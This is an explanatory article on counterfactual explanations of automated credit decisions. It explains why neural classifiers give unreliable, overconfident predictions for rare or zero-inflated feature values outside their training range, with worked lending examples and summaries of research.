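# Counterfactual explanations and rare feature values: why neural classifiers are unreliable outside their training range

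## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why are features that are mostly zero a problem for it?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example that later papers still repeat. A lender rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She learns that her income was too low without needing to understand the model, and the lender does not have to reveal trade secrets.

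The model in such a case is a classifier, a function that takes a row of features (income, age, occupation and so on) and returns a label, here "approve" or "refuse". A neural classifier with two labels first computes a single score, the logit z, by passing the features through layers of weights. It then turns the logit into a probability of approval, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a logit of 5 gives more than 99%. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the probabilities agree as well as possible with the labels of the past applicants in the training data.

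Ordinary use of a classifier runs from the row to the decision. A counterfactual search runs the other way, and starts from the decision someone would have liked. The documentation of DiCE, a software library for producing these explanations, frames the task as finding the changes to x that would lead to the desired output. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write this as an optimisation problem. With h for the classifier, x for the actual input and x′ for a changed version of it, the nearest counterfactual solves

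minimise dist(x′, x) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x) and x′ ∈ P,

where dist is some measure of how much two rows differ and P is an optional set of plausibility constraints, for instance that x′ must come from a region where real data are fairly dense.

Wachter and colleagues hold the trained weights fixed and adjust the input, whereas training adjusts the weights. They minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where x is the original input, x′ the adjusted one, f the model's output, y′ the output they want and d a distance. The formula has no P in it. The first term penalises an output far from y′, and the second penalises a large change to the input. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. They report that any optimiser good enough to train the classifier also seems good enough to find the counterfactual.

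P is optional, and without it any nearby row of numbers that gets the other label qualifies as x′, even if no applicant like that has ever existed. A counterfactual can be close to the original and still be unrealistic. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 100 methods, reproduces an example with recordings of brain activity. A real recording with the other label was at a distance of 38.29 from the original. A synthetic one was at a distance of only 3.88, but it contained a spike that made it unlike the real recordings, and an outlier detector flagged it.

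More recent definitions do name plausibility, though as one aim among several. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, the paper behind a software package of that name, define a counterfactual explanation as a point with at least some of six properties:

- validity: the model gives the desired prediction;
- proximity: the point is close to the original;
- sparsity: it differs from the original in few features;
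- plausibility: it is realistic, which they measure by its distance to the closest training rows;
- actionability: it leaves alone what nobody can change, such as country of birth;
- causality: it respects the way features influence one another.

"At least some" is a loose standard that even a point far from all data can meet. According to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), very few methods prioritize plausibility.

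### A claim about the model, not about the world

In the study of causes, where the term is older, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in the world if something had been different. A counterfactual explanation is a much narrower claim about what a fixed function outputs when certain entries in a row change and the rest stay the same.

Karimi and colleagues illustrate the difference between explanation and advice with a lender that approves applicants when their salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000 and is rejected. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, and both describe the rule correctly. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the applicant reaches the threshold with a salary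 of $85,000. Anyone who took the explanation as advice would have sought a salary $15,000 higher than necessary. In other cases, following the advice doesn't help at all, because changing one feature shifts another that cancels the benefit.

Wachter and colleagues left causal structure out on purpose. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and that one use of the explanation, letting people check their records for errors, doesn't require a causal model. That seems fair for this use. Dandl and colleagues similarly hold that an explanation without causal knowledge can show why a model decided as it did, or expose bias if a change of gender would have secured a loan. But they consider it generally unsuitable as recourse, meaning a recommendation on how to get a better decision in future.

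The distinction matters here because the problem with mostly-zero features is in the model. Even if a counterfactual is read only as a statement about the classifier and nobody acts on it, it can depend on a part of the learned function that the training data did little to shape.

People nevertheless rely on such statements for important decisions. Karimi and colleagues mention pre-trial bail, loans, job applications and medication as decisions that predictive models inform and that people may want explained. European law now gives the practice some support. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on case C-203/22, which arose from an automated credit assessment and a refused mobile phone contract of €10 a month. The court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It added that a national court could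 find it sufficient to tell them how far a change in those data would have altered the result.

### Where the training data run out

Training data cover only part of the inputs a classifier will accept. The support is the region of input space where the training distribution places data, and a prediction for an input outside the support is extrapolation. A neural classifier still produces a logit for such an input, because it is a formula that can be applied to any row of numbers.

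The border is rarely a problem for a feature such as age, because a large dataset includes adults of nearly every age. It is more often a problem for zero-inflated features, which are numerical features that are exactly zero in most rows and vary in the rest, such as capital gains, insurance claims or nights in hospital. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) singles out two such columns in Adult, a widely used income dataset. The most common value makes up 91.7% of the entries for capital gain and 95.3% for capital loss, and the paper's method guards both columns against "spurious jumps" during the search.

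Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 have the favourable label. Capital gain is 5,000 for 100 of the applicants and zero for the other 9,900. A neural classifier trained on these records rejects a new applicant whose capital gain is zero. A counterfactual search then returns the explanation that she would have been accepted with a capital gain of 50,000.

No applicant in the records had a gain of 50,000. This value is unsupported, meaning that the training data have no rows near it, or so few that they hardly constrain the model. Values can lack support in four ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

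1. The value lies beyond the largest one in the training data, as 50,000 does.
2. The value lies in a gap between zero and the smallest non-zero value. A capital gain of 2,500 is well inside the range of the column, and nobody has it.
3. The value lies in range, but very few rows carry it. Here that is 5,000 itself. A hundred rows sound like a fair number until one asks how many of them belong to applicants under 30 with low incomes, and the answer may be one or none.
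4. The value is ordinary by itself but impossible in combination with the rest of the row. If the lender's form also asks whether the applicant sold any asset during the year, "no" is a common answer and 5,000 an occasional one, but no honest applicant can give both. A search that changes only the capital gain will put them together.

Three of these appear in work that wasn't about zero-inflated features. When Wachter and colleagues first ran their search on law school records, which coded race as 0 or 1, it returned values outside that range, 2.02 and −0.65, and values between the two codes, 0.49 and 0.53. They point out that capping the column between 0 and 1 would still allow the fractions, so they forced it to be exactly 0 or 1. Keane and colleagues give a similar example of a house with 2.312 rooms, which is very close to a house with two rooms but meaningless. For combinations, a worked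 example in the DiCE documentation starts from a 50-year-old married man with some college education. One of the counterfactuals makes him 17 and changes his race, but leaves him married, with the same schooling and a 40-hour work week.

The most common safeguard is to limit the range of each variable. Wachter and colleagues kept every variable within the values seen in training in a later experiment on diabetes risk, and DiCE lets users set permitted ranges by hand. In the example, a limit at 5,000 would rule out 50,000 but allow 2,500. A more elaborate version requires the whole row to lie in the convex hull of the real data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every data point. *PAR* (2026), a paper on generating recourse, objects that this test can still admit outliers from regions of low density. For the capital-gain column alone, the hull is the full range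 from 0 to 5,000, including the empty middle.

A value can be unsupported by one set of training data and still occur in practice. Many people make capital gains of 50,000, for example, and a lender with different customers would have such gains in its records.

### What standardisation does to a rare value

Engineers usually standardise each feature before giving it to a neural network, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that incomes in the tens of thousands do not outweigh ages in the tens. If a feature roughly follows a bell curve, its standardised values nearly always fall between −3 and 3. For example, if applicants' ages have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, a 76-year-old has a standardised age of 3.

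Capital gain behaves otherwise. Its mean is 1% of 5,000, which is 50. Its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 5,000² = 247,500, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of about 497.5. Subtracting 50 and dividing by 497.5 then gives the inputs that the network receives:

| Capital gain | Training rows with this value | Standardised value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | −0.10 |
| 2,500 | none | 4.92 |
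| 5,000 | 100 | 9.95 |
| 50,000 | none | 100.4 |

An age as far from its own mean as 50,000 is from 50 would belong to an applicant about 1,245 years old.

The size of the sum has nothing to do with where the 5,000 ends up. Suppose that a share p of rows holds a single non-zero value v and the rest hold zero. The mean is pv and the standard deviation is v√(p(1 − p)), so the standardised non-zero value is

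(v − pv) / (v√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p),

and v has cancelled. Only rarity is left. When half the rows are non-zero the result is 1, at 10% it is 3, at 1% it is 9.95, and at one row in a thousand it is 31.6. The rarer the value, the larger the number that reaches the network when the value does occur. A counterfactual k times as large as v lands at (k − p)/√(p(1 − p)), or roughly k times further out again, which is how 50,000 arrives at 100.

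In real columns, the non-zero gains vary, which widens the standard deviation and brings the typical gain closer to the column's mean. If the non-zero gains in the example had a standard deviation equal to their own mean, their average would be 7.0 standard deviations above the column's mean instead of 9.95. The effect would be weaker but still present, and the largest gains would be well above 7.

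### Rare values and rare labels

The example contains two kinds of scarcity that are easy to confuse. Only 10% of applicants have the favourable label, which is class imbalance. Only 1% have a capital gain, which is scarcity in a feature. Either can occur without the other. If the lender had approved 5,000 of the 10,000 applicants, the labels would be balanced, but the data would still have only 100 applicants with a gain. If applicants' gains had been spread evenly from zero to 100,000, 10% of applicants could still have had the favourable label, but a gain of 50,000 would have had hundreds of close neighbours.

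Class imbalance leaves a model with little evidence about one of its two answers, while a rare feature value leaves it with little evidence about how one input affects either answer. People probably confuse the two because some rows have both the rare label and the rare value. Suppose 10% of applicants have the favourable label and 1%, or 100 applicants, have a capital gain. If capital gain has no bearing on approval, about 10 of those 100 have the favourable label; if a gain always secures approval, all 100 do. The network could learn entirely different things about capital gains in these two cases, even though the overall percentages are the same.

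Class imbalance determines where most searches for a counterfactual begin. Of the 9,000 applicants with the unfavourable label, at least 8,900 have a capital gain of exactly zero, which is −0.10 on the standardised scale. Nearly everyone who might want an explanation therefore starts at that value, and any change to their capital gain moves them away from the only value with plentiful records.

### What the records leave open

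Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, describe "improvisations" by classifiers in regions without training data. To produce some deliberately, they trained a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) on two features of the iris data, a small set of flower measurements. They chose a setting that made it assign two small regions to one class, although neither contained any training flowers. They then generated counterfactuals for the test flowers, and 17.8% of these could not be connected to a real, correctly classified flower of the new class by a path that stayed within that class. The set-up is contrived, so the percentage is weak evidence about lending models. But the experiment shows that a counterfactual can be valid, meaning that the model does give it the other label, without any observed case to support it.

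The refused applicant may be in the same position. The capital-gain column contains only two values, −0.10 and 9.95. A logit that rises in a straight line through both values and keeps rising fits the records, but a logit that levels off after 5,000 or one that turns and falls would fit them equally well. Three such models could agree on all 10,000 applicants and still disagree completely about her at 50,000. The search would report 50,000 as her counterfactual only if training had happened to produce a model that still approves her at that value. The records cannot be used to distinguish between the three models, so something else must determine the model's output at 50,000.

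## What does a trained model predict beyond the range of its data?

Beyond the range of its training data, a neural classifier's output depends on its architecture and learned weights. In the most common kind of network, the logit eventually follows a straight line as a feature such as capital gain increases. If that line rises, a large enough gain will get the refused applicant approved, and if it falls, any large enough gain will lead to refusal, regardless of how a real lender would judge the gain.

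### Straight lines joined at kinks

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function, the activation. In a ReLU network the activation is max(0, s), which leaves a positive sum s unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The last layer applies no activation, and its result is the logit.

For any given input, some units are on and the others are off. The off units contribute nothing and the on units pass on their sums, so the network computes a single weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A slightly different input usually leaves the same units on, so the same weights and constant apply. Further away, some unit switches on or off, which changes the slope but does not make the output jump.

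*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) formally describes how a ReLU network divides the input space into regions. The number of regions is finite because N units allow at most 2^N combinations of on and off. Each region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. Within a region, the network computes Vx + a for an input x, where the matrix V and vector a are fixed.

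A single ReLU unit can account for the difference between the three logits that fit the lender's records equally well. Let z be the standardised capital gain, and suppose that with the refused applicant's other features held fixed her logit is

−2.2 + 0.3z + c·max(0, z − 10).

The last term is a unit that switches on at z = 10, which corresponds to a gain of about 5,025. No applicant in the records has a gain that high, so the value of c does not affect the prediction for any training row.

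| c | Logit at z = −0.10 (no gain) | Logit at z = 9.95 (5,000) | Logit at z = 100 (50,000) | Probability of approval at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.23 | 0.79 | 27.8 | almost 100% |
| −0.3 | −2.23 | 0.79 | 0.8 | 69% |
| −0.6 | −2.23 | 0.79 | −26.2 | almost 0% |

Training can't distinguish between these values of c. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error on the training rows. Changing c doesn't affect that error, so c keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the engineers added a penalty on large weights.

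### Why confidence rises with distance

The main theorem of Hein and colleagues covers neural classifiers with any number of classes. The network computes a score f_k for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^(f_k) by the sum of e^(f_r) over all classes r. With two classes, the logit is the difference between the two scores.

Take almost any input x and multiply it by a number α. As α grows without limit, the probability of one of the classes tends to 1. The theorem needs one condition, that no region gives two classes identical rows in V. Hein and colleagues find it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this, unless its output were constant anyway. The proof is short:

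1. The points αx lie on a ray. A straight line that has left a convex region cannot re-enter it, and the number of regions is finite, so from some α onwards the ray stays in one region for good.
2. In that region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class.
3. The class with the largest v_k·x pulls ahead of every other class by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and the constants a_k stop mattering.
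4. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probability of the leading class tends to 1. The word "almost" covers inputs for which two classes tie exactly.

A test of this on image classifiers used images of random noise and measured the smallest factor α by which an image had to be multiplied to make the network 99.9% confident. Over 10,000 trials, the median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Common safeguards don't help. Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax, a standard correction for overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger. Referring low-confidence cases to a human will not catch these inputs, because the network's confidence in them is high.

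The theorem scales every feature at once, whereas a counterfactual often changes only one. But the argument needs nothing more than a ray, and raising a single feature also moves the input along a ray. Write e_j for the vector with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. For large enough t,

f_k(x + t·e_j) = a_k + t·V_kj,

where V_kj is the coefficient of class k on feature j in the last region, and a_k now gathers everything that does not depend on t, including the contributions of all the other features. The class with the largest coefficient on feature j wins, with a probability that tends to 1.

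For the lender, this means that a large enough capital gain outweighs income, age and occupation together, and does so in the same direction for everyone. If the network approves one applicant because of an enormous gain, it will approve any applicant whose gain is large enough. The direction is the same because the function has finitely many linear pieces, so two applicants' scores can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their rows. Adding the same gain to both leaves that distance unchanged. If their scores eventually had different slopes, the gap between them would grow without limit, so the slopes must be equal.

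The exception is a tie between the coefficients on feature j, as in the network with c = −0.3. A tie in one column is more plausible than two identical rows, since it happens whenever all the units that carry the feature's influence have switched off, but it still seems unusual. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small networks with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. Outside that interval, the outputs of 14 networks grew without limit on both sides. In the remaining network, every unit happened to have a positive input weight, and the output returned to a constant on the left.

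### What a small error does at a distance

With c = 0, the model predicts a 9.7% probability of approval for the applicant without a capital gain and 69% with a gain of 5,000. With a gain of 50,000, the predicted probability of rejection is less than one in a trillion. A hundred rows of data support the 69% prediction, but none support the prediction for a gain of 50,000.

An error of δ in the coefficient shifts the logit by δ·z. If 0.3 should have been 0.32, the logit is wrong by 0.002 for applicants without a gain, by 0.2 at 5,000 and by 2 at 50,000. This error is harmless here, because logits of 27.8 and 29.8 lead to the same decision. Such errors matter more when the effect is weak. Suppose one network has learned a coefficient of 0.01 and another 0.03. For 100 applicants like her with a gain of 5,000, the first would predict about 11 approvals and the second about 13, a difference that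 could easily arise by chance. At 50,000, the first gives her a 23% chance of approval and the second 69%. The two networks therefore make opposite decisions about her, and the records contain almost no evidence for preferring either. No learning procedure could recover such a coefficient precisely from so few rows.

*Trust Issues* (2020) describes an experiment close to this situation. It used two sets of hospital records and multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set.

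The experimenters repeated this a hundred times for each model and factor, and checked whether the model's uncertainty could distinguish the altered rows from the originals. They measured this with the AUC-ROC, the chance that an altered row gets a higher uncertainty than an original one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score should rise as the altered feature becomes more extreme. In most models it fell far below 0.5, meaning the models were more certain about the corrupted patients than about the real ones. *Know Your Limits* (2020) then proved that, under mild assumptions, the usual measures of a ReLU classifier's uncertainty settle at a fixed level as a single feature moves further and further from the data.

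### How soon the line straightens, and whether it is the right line

Hein and colleagues' theorem describes behaviour in the limit, so it doesn't establish whether a network's predictions already follow a straight line at a standardised value of 100. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, tested this closer to the data by fitting straight lines to the predictions of trained ReLU networks outside the training range. The lines always accounted for more than 99% of the variation, across networks of different depths and widths and with different training settings. Predictions therefore seem to become linear almost immediately outside the training range.

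Xu and colleagues' first theorem supports the finding under narrower assumptions. It covers a two-layer network that learns by minimising squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale, and learns in infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to a well-understood kind of regression, so they could calculate the result. If an input at distance t from the origin in direction v moves a further distance h in that direction, the change in output approaches β_v·h as t grows, where β_v is a constant for that direction. The difference between the actual change and β_v·h shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

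A ReLU network can therefore match a curve inside its training range and still continue in a straight line beyond it. In their experiments, networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. If a lender counted capital gains in an applicant's favor only up to some amount, a network trained only on gains below that amount could not learn the limit from its data.

If the true relationship is linear, a straight continuation has the right shape, but the network may still learn the wrong slope. The second theorem gives a condition under which it learns the right one. With the same kind of network and training, if the target is linear and the data cover all directions, the predictions converge to the target everywhere as the number of training rows grows. Covering all directions means that the support of the data contains a connected set that every ray from the origin meets.

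To test the condition, Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear targets with different sets of training data. Errors outside the range were small when the data covered all directions. They were much larger when one feature had the same value in every row, or when some features took values of only one sign. A linear regression would also fail on the constant feature, since a column that never changes carries no information about its effect. But it would still extrapolate well from the one-sided features. The ReLU networks did not, because their predictions, unlike a linear regression's, can bend in directions without data.

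A zero-inflated feature resembles both of these cases. In the lender's data, 99% of rows have the same capital gain, and the remaining 1% all differ from it in the same direction. The theorem's condition fails because a connected set cannot cross the gap between −0.10 and 9.95. The set has to stay at one of the two values, so it misses every ray that points to the other side of zero. A column with gains of all sizes might satisfy the condition in theory, because the theorem allows for unlimited data, but it would help less with limited data. The missing side does little harm by itself, since nobody needs predictions for negative capital gains. The greater problem is that 100 rows cover very few of the directions that combine a large gain with a particular age, income and occupation.

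The theorems do not strictly apply to the lender's classifier, which has a finite width, probably has more than two layers, and would normally be trained with a loss designed for probabilities. The architecture alone implies that the logit eventually becomes linear, but the evidence that this happens soon after inputs leave the training range comes mainly from the experiments.

### Evidence that networks fall back on the average

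Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite. As inputs became less familiar, predictions drifted towards the best constant guess, the output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For the lender, that guess is a 10% chance of approval. If the lender's network behaved this way, a capital gain of 50,000 would bring the refused applicant's probability back to about 10%, and the search would have found no counterfactual there.

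They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unfamiliar data: noisy and blurred pictures, sketches of objects the network had learned to classify from photographs, skin images from other countries, and reviews by other customers. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate, simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The more accurately this model separated the two, the closer the main network's predictions came to the best constant guess. The pattern held for three different loss functions.

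They attribute this to trained layers responding strongly to only a few directions in the activations they receive. Familiar inputs produce activations along those directions, but unfamiliar inputs mostly don't, so their signal weakens from layer to layer. The final output then comes mainly from the biases, which on their own produced something close to the best constant guess in the networks they examined. They also prove a version of this for deep ReLU networks, assuming no input has a length greater than 1.

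They report two exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead the network, the activations became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. When they added scattered noisy pixels to photographs of faces, a network that estimated age gave higher and higher ages. They suspect that it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Both exceptions are relevant to counterfactuals, because a counterfactual search also alters an input to change the output, and a rising capital gain, like rougher skin texture, increases something the network already uses as evidence.

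Changing one column of a table without limit also differs from these image and text shifts because a pixel has a maximum brightness and a sentence can contain only words from a fixed vocabulary. Noise changes thousands of pixels slightly in unrelated directions, so the effects can cancel. By contrast, raising the capital gain by t adds t times the same set of weights to the first layer, so the activations there grow in proportion to t. The assumption about length also matters, because in a ReLU network without biases, like the one in the proof, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100. An unfamiliar input that keeps only a hundredth of the usual signal at length 1 would therefore recover all of it at length 100.

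Rocha and colleagues argue for a different reconciliation but do not test it. They say that softmax outputs cannot diverge, that normalisation layers keep activations bounded, and that a network with many inputs falls back on its biases, whereas a regression network with few inputs and no normalisation diverges. The softmax argument doesn't help, because the logit behind a probability can grow without limit even though the probability can't exceed 1, and a probability of nearly 1 is far from a best guess of 10%. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation either, since Kang and colleagues saw similar patterns in networks with and without it.

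The results of Hein and colleagues suggest that the two findings can hold for the same network. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 99% on real digits and 46% on noise images within the normal range of brightness. For one set of small photographs, the figures were 95% and 83%. Kang and colleagues would expect this drop in confidence on unfamiliar inputs. But multiplying the noise by a median factor of 1.5 for the digits, or 8.1 for the photographs, raised the same classifiers' confidence to 99.9%. Kang and colleagues tested no tables, so applying this to a single column of a table is an inference. The hospital experiment did change single columns, and most models became more confident.

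### Models that level off

Tree-based models behave differently from neural networks far beyond the data. Decision trees sort rows by thresholds. With only 0 and 5,000 in the capital-gain column, a tree would typically place its threshold halfway, at 2,500, and treat all larger gains alike. Popular methods such as XGBoost add up many trees, and the sum is also constant beyond the last threshold. These models therefore treat a gain of 50,000 the same as a gain of 5,000. This may be wrong, but it reflects the outcomes of 100 real applicants. Between 0 and 5,000, trees are no better than networks. The tree treats a gain of 2,501 like one of 5,000 and a gain of 2,499 like no gain, although no applicant has ever had either amount.

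Networks with saturating activations, such as the sigmoid, also level off, because each unit's output approaches a fixed value, but not necessarily at a sensible height. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the target never exceeds 9, and its output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If the lender used a sigmoid network, the logit at 50,000 would be bounded, but it could still be far enough from zero, in either direction, to give a near-certain prediction.

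Layer normalisation has a similar effect on a ReLU network. For each input, it rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread. If the capital gain grows until it dominates those activations, the rescaling cancels the growth and the logit tends towards a constant. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) makes the corresponding claim in its title. The prediction stays bounded, but it can still be wrong.

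Radial basis function networks come closest to admitting ignorance. They compare an input with each training row and add up contributions that fade with distance, so far from all the data every class has a score near zero. Hein and colleagues prove that the probabilities then become nearly equal. Let r be the distance to the nearest training row, γ the rate at which contributions fade, K the number of classes and A a constant that depends on the learned weights. Every probability lies within ε of 1/K once

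r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(A / log(1 + Kε)).

With two classes, the predicted probability is then 50%, even though only 10% of applicants have the favourable label. If the lender approves everyone above 50%, the decision at 50,000 depends on the tiny difference that remains between the scores, so the label is close to arbitrary. The probability is a useful warning of this, but a search that looks only at the label would miss it.

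### Equally good fits that disagree

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that the usual checks of a model's accuracy often can't identify the fit that continues correctly beyond the training range. Suppose that two candidate functions have a root-mean-square difference of ε over the training range, and that the n observations carry random noise with standard deviation σ. Any method of choosing between the candidates will then recognise at least one of them, when it is the true function, with a probability of at most Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

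If ε is a twentieth of σ, 100 observations give a probability of at most 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and 10,000 observations raise the limit to 99%. If ε is zero, the limit stays at 50% however many observations there are. The three versions of the lender's network differ only beyond z = 10, so ε is zero for them. Testing them on held-out applicants from the same records would not help, because those applicants have the same two capital gains. The proof covers numerical outcomes with normally distributed noise, not labels, but labels also can't distinguish three networks whose probabilities are identical on every row.

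Aguilar and colleagues also show that data from just outside the range can identify the right network. If the refused applicant had a capital gain of 10,000, the three networks would give approval probabilities of 98%, 69% and 10%. Data on twenty otherwise similar applicants with that gain would usually be enough to identify the right network, while data on another 10,000 applicants without a gain would not help.

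In one experiment, a network learned the sine function between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% inside that interval and 156% between π and 3π. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. But this success depended on the true function being a sine wave. A certain polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine over the training interval, and if it had been the true function, the second network would have been off by almost 100% outside. People who choose the inputs and the type of model are in effect choosing how the predictions continue beyond the training range, and they need a reason for that choice from outside the data.

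When nobody makes that choice, the prediction can depend on chance. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, trained 100 small ReLU networks on a task with only two possible inputs, 0 and 1, each of which was also its own label. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. All of them classified 0 and 1 correctly, but their predictions between the two varied widely. The space between 0 and 1 is a simple version of the gap in the lender's column. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made the networks much more predictable in that space. The noise trained them to treat inputs near 0 like 0 and inputs near 1 like 1, which may not be correct.

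Disagreement between seeds is therefore good evidence that the data do not determine the answer, but agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because networks of the same type tend to extrapolate in similar ways. Rocha and colleagues tested groups of networks on a function that follows an exact mathematical rule. For 56.3% of the test points far from the data, the groups made confident but wrong predictions, even though someone who had recovered the rule could have worked out the answer from the training data alone.

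### Models trained in advance on other tables

Since about 2022, researchers have developed tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on millions of artificial or real tables. The user supplies a training table together with the new rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. The best-known family is TabPFN.

Some of these models seem to have built-in limits. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model's class probabilities are weighted averages of the labels in the user's training table, with more weight on rows that it treats as similar to the new one. The model also processes several versions of the table, some with extreme values compressed. Judging from this design, it would probably treat a capital gain of 50,000 much like one of 5,000, as a tree does. The predicted probability of approval can still be near 100%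 if nearly all the weight falls on approved applicants.

Limits of this kind prevent extreme predictions but don't make predictions accurate. Aguilar and colleagues asked an earlier TabPFN model to extend x² from x between 1 and 2 up to x = 10. Its predictions stayed within the range of outcomes in the training data, and its error was about 85%, even with both variables on a logarithmic scale, where x² is a straight line. An ordinary linear regression on the same scale had an error of 3%.

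Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared nine such models on data from unfamiliar populations. They used a credit dataset in which the share of people who repaid differed between training and test, a dataset on lead in children's blood, split by household poverty, and a survey of American voters with the South held back for testing. They measured how well each model ranked people with the label above people without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the new populations. They conclude that pretraining on real tables gives no special protection. However, they count TabPFN-3 as pretrained on real tables, but Prior Labs state that it trained only on synthetic data.

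Small losses in this test are poor evidence about extreme values. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) distinguish between new data with the same kinds of rows in different proportions, familiar values in unfamiliar combinations, and values outside the training support. A change of population can involve all three, but much of it is likely to be a change in proportions. Because the score is an average over everyone, a model could fail completely on the one person in a hundred with an unusual value while barely lowering its score. Loza and colleagues did not test what the nine models predict when one column in a row is moved far past its largest training value. They also didn't run tree ensembles for comparison, so their results can't show whether foundation models handle a capital gain of 50,000 better than XGBoost does.

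## Why do networks learn rare feature values badly?

Beyond its training data, a network continues a slope set by the weights it learned from that data. In the lender's records, 100 rows out of 10,000 carry nearly all the information about capital gains, and learning from so few rows can go wrong in two opposite ways. The weight on capital gain may hardly move from its random starting value, or a penalty on large weights may hold it near zero, so that the model ignores gains whatever the 100 rows contain. Or the weight may fit those rows too closely, so that a coincidence among them becomes a strong rule. The result depends heavily on how engineers scale the column, the penalty they put on large weights, and the training algorithm they choose.

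### The gradient of one weight

Take one unit in the first layer of the lender's network. It computes

s = wx + b + (contributions of the other features),

where x is the capital gain, w its weight and b the bias. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. By the chain rule,

∂loss/∂w = δ·x and ∂loss/∂b = δ,

where δ = ∂loss/∂s is the unit's error signal, the rate at which the loss on this row would change if the unit's sum rose slightly.

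If a feature x is zero in a row, the derivative for its weight w is also zero, no matter how badly the network predicts that row. The bias and the weights of nonzero features change, but w doesn't.

Engineers rarely feed in raw dollars, because an x of 5,000 would multiply the gradient by 5,000 and a single step could throw the weight far off. One common alternative is min–max scaling, which maps the smallest value in the column to 0 and the largest to 1. The zeros then remain zeros and the 100 gains become ones. If p is the share of non-zero rows, the average gradient for w over the whole table is

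p·E[δ | x = 1],

the average error signal among applicants with a gain, multiplied by 0.01.

In practice, the algorithm takes a step after every small batch of rows instead of after the whole table. With batches of 64, the chance that a batch contains no applicant with a gain is 0.99^64, or about 53%. The algorithm therefore learns nothing about w in more than half of its steps, and in most of the others it learns about w from only one applicant.

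Rarity slows learning considerably. Suppose the lender approved 69 of the 100 applicants with a gain and about 10% of the rest, and a one-layer model already has the right bias of −2.2. To reproduce the 69%, w, the weight on having a gain, has to rise from 0 to 3.0. With a learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient in each step) of 0.1, the first steps add an average of 0.0006 to w. After 20 passes through all 10,000 rows, w would be about 1.5, and the model would give applicants with a gain a 33% chance of approval. If engineers stopped training there, the model would badly underestimate these applicants' chances but be accurate for almost everyone else.

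The same factor p appears in research on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's internal activity into many features, most of which are inactive at any given moment. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives that, for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, averaging over inputs multiplies the gradient by ρ, so the same error produces a smaller update when the feature is rarer. The paper proposes a learning rule that compensates exactly for rarity. In a test on synthetic data with 16,384 known features, a method combining this rule with a new way of computing the activations recovered the features better and in fewer updates than conventional variants.

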